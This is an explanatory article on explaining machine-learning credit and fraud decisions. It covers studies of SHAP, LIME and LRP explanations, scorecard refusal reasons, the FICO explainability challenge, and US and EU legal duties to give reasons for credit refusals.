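The novices knew some machine learning, and most of the participants had a graduate degree. A loan officer who has never trained a model would probably find the charts harder to read, and may be at least as ready to take them at face value. Loan officers know more about borrowers than data scientists do, which could help them recognize an implausible reason. But noticing the fault planted in the income data took no special knowledge, since everyone knows that people do not get a large pay rise at 38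 and lose it at 39.

The comparison has limits, because the data scientists were judging a whole model and a loan officer decides one case at a time. An officer would rarely see the curve with the spike in it, only that "age: 38" counted strongly in one applicant's favour. A bank would therefore be unwise to rely on its officers to find a model's faults, or to assume that its data scientists have found them because they have looked at the charts.

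### Goodwill payments at a carmaker

When a customer's car needs a repair, a manufacturer may pay part of the bill as goodwill. At BMW, assessors use suggestions from a black-box model to decide how much of the labour and parts costs to cover. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, added explanations based on SHAP and surveyed 23 people at the company. Of these, 11 used the model, six had built it, and six, such as managers and auditors, scrutinised it.

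The most popular of four designs, especially among the users, was a text that ranked the facts behind a suggestion and described the decision logic, without giving numbers for how much each fact had counted. The typical participant agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would lead them to follow the suggestion, and would help them finish faster.

The researchers had expected people to prefer rules, because the company already used a system of rules for these decisions. But that system was a decade old and had become so complicated that it might no longer count as interpretable. The assessors' bad experience with it probably put them off rules. An organisation that chooses an interpretable model has to keep it short as people propose exceptions, or its staff may end up unable to read it.

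The survey gives a useful account of what the assessors liked, but it can't show that they made better decisions. It had no comparison group without explanations, and it asked people whether they would work faster instead of timing them. Haas and colleagues think involving the staff in the design improved their attitude to the system, so the explanations may account for only part of the rise in trust.

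Trust is useful only when the predictions are correct, and the survey did not distinguish between good and bad suggestions. Haas and colleagues recognise the danger of over-reliance and recommend monitoring whether assessors accept or reject the model's suggestions too readily.

In the fraud trial with the realistic fraud rate, the analysts were most confident when they saw explanations from LIME, although they also lost the most revenue with them. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, 33% with TreeInterpreter, 27% with SHAP and 24% with the score alone.

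The professionals rated the information as much poorer when the explanations were random or irrelevant, so they could tell a plausible explanation from nonsense. But they referred no more payments to a senior colleague than with the real explanations, and their decisions were no worse. A rating can show that an explanation looks sensible to a professional without showing that it affects what the professional does.

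### What people who produce explanations report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. About two-thirds worked in universities, so the survey represents specialists better than companies. Thirty-four had used post-hoc methods, and half of these intended their explanations for experts in fields other than machine learning.

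The 34 professionals had mostly used feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP and LRP, but their use was spread over 16 techniques. They often chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%), and less often because rigorous research supported it (29%). Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had trouble explaining the results to the people who were supposed to use them.

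The other nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven said these models had helped significantly with their goals, and two said they had helped moderately. Among users of post-hoc methods, 44% reported significant help and 32% moderate help. The difference favours interpretable models, but nine people is a very small sample, and those who chose such models may have had easier problems or believed more strongly in the approach. Rudin is also one of the paper's authors.

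Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. More than three-quarters of the post-hoc group reported at least moderate help, but only 12% had tested their explanations in a study with users.

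## Credit decisions, where reasons must be given

Unlike a carmaker, which can choose whether to explain a goodwill payment, a bank in the United States must give specific reasons when it refuses someone a loan. European law also gives many refused customers a right to an explanation. A loan officer who had no part in building the model often passes on the reasons. How the officer gets the reasons depends on whether the bank uses a scorecard or a complex model.

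### Reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard is a table that lenders use to score applicants. In the invented example below, more points mean lower risk, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 60.

| Fact | Possible points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | None: 30; one: 18; two or more: 5 | One: 18 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30%: 25; 30–70%: 15; over 70%: 5 | 80%: 5 |
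| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years: 20; 3–10 years: 14; under 3 years: 6 | 1 year: 6 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 0–1: 15; 2–3: 10; 4 or more: 4 | Two: 10 |
| **Total** | | **39** |

To find the reasons for the refusal, the officer works out how far the applicant's points on each line fall short of a standard, then ranks the shortfalls. The standard could be the most points possible on that line or the average among people who got a loan.

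| Fact | Shortfall from the maximum | Average of successful applicants | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 12 | 29 | 11 |
| Share of limit in use | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Recent applications | 5 | 12 | 2 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first standard gives the share of the limit in use and the age of the oldest account, while the second gives the late payment and the share of the limit in use. Scorecards therefore require a choice of comparison, as SHAP does, but with a scorecard the officer can see the choice and redo the subtraction.

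The officer can also tell the applicant what would have to change. Cutting the share in use to 60% adds 10 points, and a year without late payments adds 12. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring the score to 61 if nothing else changes.

A reason taken from a readable table can still be useless to the applicant. In the five-line table from FICO's data, the applicant with a score of 8 got six points from the external risk estimate. An officer could truthfully name that estimate as the main reason, but could not say what the applicant should do about it.

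### Reasons from a complex model

With a neural network, software has to find the reasons. It computes SHAP or LRP scores, discards the inputs that helped the applicant, ranks the rest, and turns the top few into sentences for the letter.

Suppose a bank uses the small loan network from earlier and requires a score of 2. The applicant with two accounts and one year in the job has a score of 1, so the bank refuses the loan. The reasons given in the refusal letter depend on how the bank computes them.

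| Method | Accounts | Years in job | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with one account and three years | 0 | −3 | Time in current job |
| Basic LRP | −2 | +3 | Number of open accounts |
| LRP, positive contributions only | +0.67 | +0.33 | None |

The SHAP letter gives a true reason, because one more year in the job would raise the score to 4, but the applicant can only wait for that year to pass. The letter doesn't mention accounts, although closing one account today would raise the score to 2 and secure the loan.

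The basic LRP letter contains a reason the applicant can act on, but closing both accounts would still leave the score at 1. The third letter contains no reason, because both relevance scores are positive.

Overlapping columns can also put the reasons in the wrong order. If a network has three columns about late payments, SHAP might give each of them −2 and give "time in current job" −3. Time in current job would then rank first, although late payments together lowered the applicant's score twice as much. A lender can avoid this by adding up the SHAP values of related columns before ranking them.

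*No silver bullet for AI explainability* describes a test that Ksenia Ponomareva and Simone Caenazzo, analysts at the consultancy Riskcare, ran on credit-card data. Their relevance analysis of a neural network identified gender, education and marital status as significant factors in default. When they measured how the output responded to changes in the inputs, late payments stood out. Late payment is the only one of these factors that a customer can change.

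In the United States, those reasons would also be evidence of possible illegal discrimination, because lenders may not discriminate by sex or marital status. Both analyses could be right, since they measure different things. A lender that reported only the late payments would send a more helpful letter but might still be using an unlawful model.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO invited researchers to predict which borrowers would fail to repay and to explain their models. It released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 facts from a credit bureau. Borrowers counted as failing to repay if they had fallen at least 90 days behind during the first two years. About half had, which is far more than most lenders would expect. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore be right about half the time.

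Rudin's team entered an interpretable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model sorts the 23 columns into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group produces a risk estimate, and a weighted sum combines the ten estimates. For example, an external risk estimate of 68 adds 1.017 points of risk to its group, while one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.

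For some columns, the team also forced the predicted risk to move in only one direction as the value increases. A longer credit history, for instance, can never raise the predicted risk, so an officer can safely say that it would not count against the applicant.

The team published a fuller comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The table shows the models' accuracy on data not used to train them. For the last column, the team first split each input into ranges, such as "external risk estimate below 64", and put missing values in separate categories.

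| Model | Original columns | Columns split into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (the team's) | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Best of six neural networks | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The additive model beat the best neural network by 0.7 points, a small difference given that each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test portions. Using ranges made a bigger difference than the choice of model, raising the accuracy of logistic regression and the best neural network by 3.2 points each, and a range is as easy to read as the original column. On this dataset, the team lost no accuracy by using a readable model.

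The team also showed how to draw reasons from the model. For one applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, the software picked the two groups that added most to the risk and the two weightiest conditions in each:

- a bad enough late-payment record in the past 12 months
- a late payment at some point on at least 5% of accounts
- an average account age of 48 months or less
- an average account age of 69 months or less

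The last two are the same fact, so the applicant really gets three reasons. Nor can anyone quickly make their accounts older.

Chen and colleagues criticise the reasons that lenders draw from black-box models, because a bank might refuse one person for having "too many accounts open" and lend to another with the same number. This can happen with any scorecard, including their own, since the second person may have gained points elsewhere. But a scorecard lets an officer point to the lines where the two people differ.

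Their software can also give a reason that holds for every matching case in the data. For example, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people who had an external risk estimate below 63 and were using more than 73% of their credit limit. This rule is guaranteed only for those past cases, and it summarises the model's predictions without showing how the model calculates them.

In 2021 Chen and colleagues gave an example of two messages a credit agency might send the same person. One praises them for using little of their credit, and the other warns that they have fewer than five accounts. Chen and colleagues call the messages contradictory, but the person could satisfy both by opening another account and leaving it unused. The problem is that neither message shows how much each step would matter.

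FICO's experts evaluated the entry and gave the team a Recognition Award. IBM won first place with a model that had two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the most accurate model. To judge the explanations, FICO hid the model's predictions and asked data scientists who knew the field to work them out from the explanations.

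That is a test of simulatability, and two short rules are well suited to it. *AI Explainability 360* suggests that decision-makers may prefer such models, especially when short of time. The contest didn't test this, because the judges were data scientists and had no loans to decide. The loan-approval experiment by Cau and Spano did measure decisions but included no interpretable model.

The 2018 paper says it is unclear whether the work served FICO's needs as well as those of its customers, since a company may prefer to keep its model secret.

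### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons in writing. Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, adds detail. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, quoted the main rules in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022):

- The lender must give the principal reasons. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough.
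- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender must name a factor even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of a car.
- The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

These rules require reasons to be true but not necessarily useful, so the letter can give "time in current job" if it was a principal reason. It is less clear whether the letter could leave out the number of accounts, which SHAP scored at zero even though closing one account would have reversed the refusal. The rules the CFPB quoted contain no formula for deciding which factors are principal.

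The CFPB added that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders would have to check that the approximation is accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

The CFPB withdrew this guidance, also known as *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, whatever model they use.

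### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the EU as case C-203/22. The court summarised its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer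 may see.

A list of relevance scores fits this judgment poorly, because it shows which data mattered but little about how the model used them. A statement such as "With one account instead of two, you would have got the loan" is closer to what the court suggested, and a lender with a neural network can find such statements by running the network again on changed data. A lender with a scorecard might also fail to meet the judgment if it sent customers the table without explaining their points.

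*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people seriously affected by decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. Systems that detect financial fraud are an exception, so this right would not help a customer whose payment a fraud model had blocked.

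Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. In lending, the article may therefore mainly affect loans where an officer uses a model's score but makes the final decision.

In practice, borrowers cannot use the right in Article 86 of the AI Act before 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, and for credit assessment they now start on 2 December 2027. According to a working document from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Even after that, the Act will cover a private lender's existing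 system only if its design changes significantly.

### Whether a lender needs an interpretable model

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. American law requires accurate reasons, and European law requires an intelligible explanation. The withdrawn CFPB guidance came closest to restricting lenders' choice of model, but it ruled out only models for which a lender could not state accurate reasons.

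Complying takes more work with a neural network than with a scorecard. An officer with a scorecard can check a letter by subtraction, but a lender with a neural network has to show that its software identifies the factors that lowered the score. It could take a sample of past refusals, change each factor named in the letter to a typical successful applicant's value, and count how often the score rises. It should also change the factors the letters left out, since one of them might have been enough to reverse the decision.
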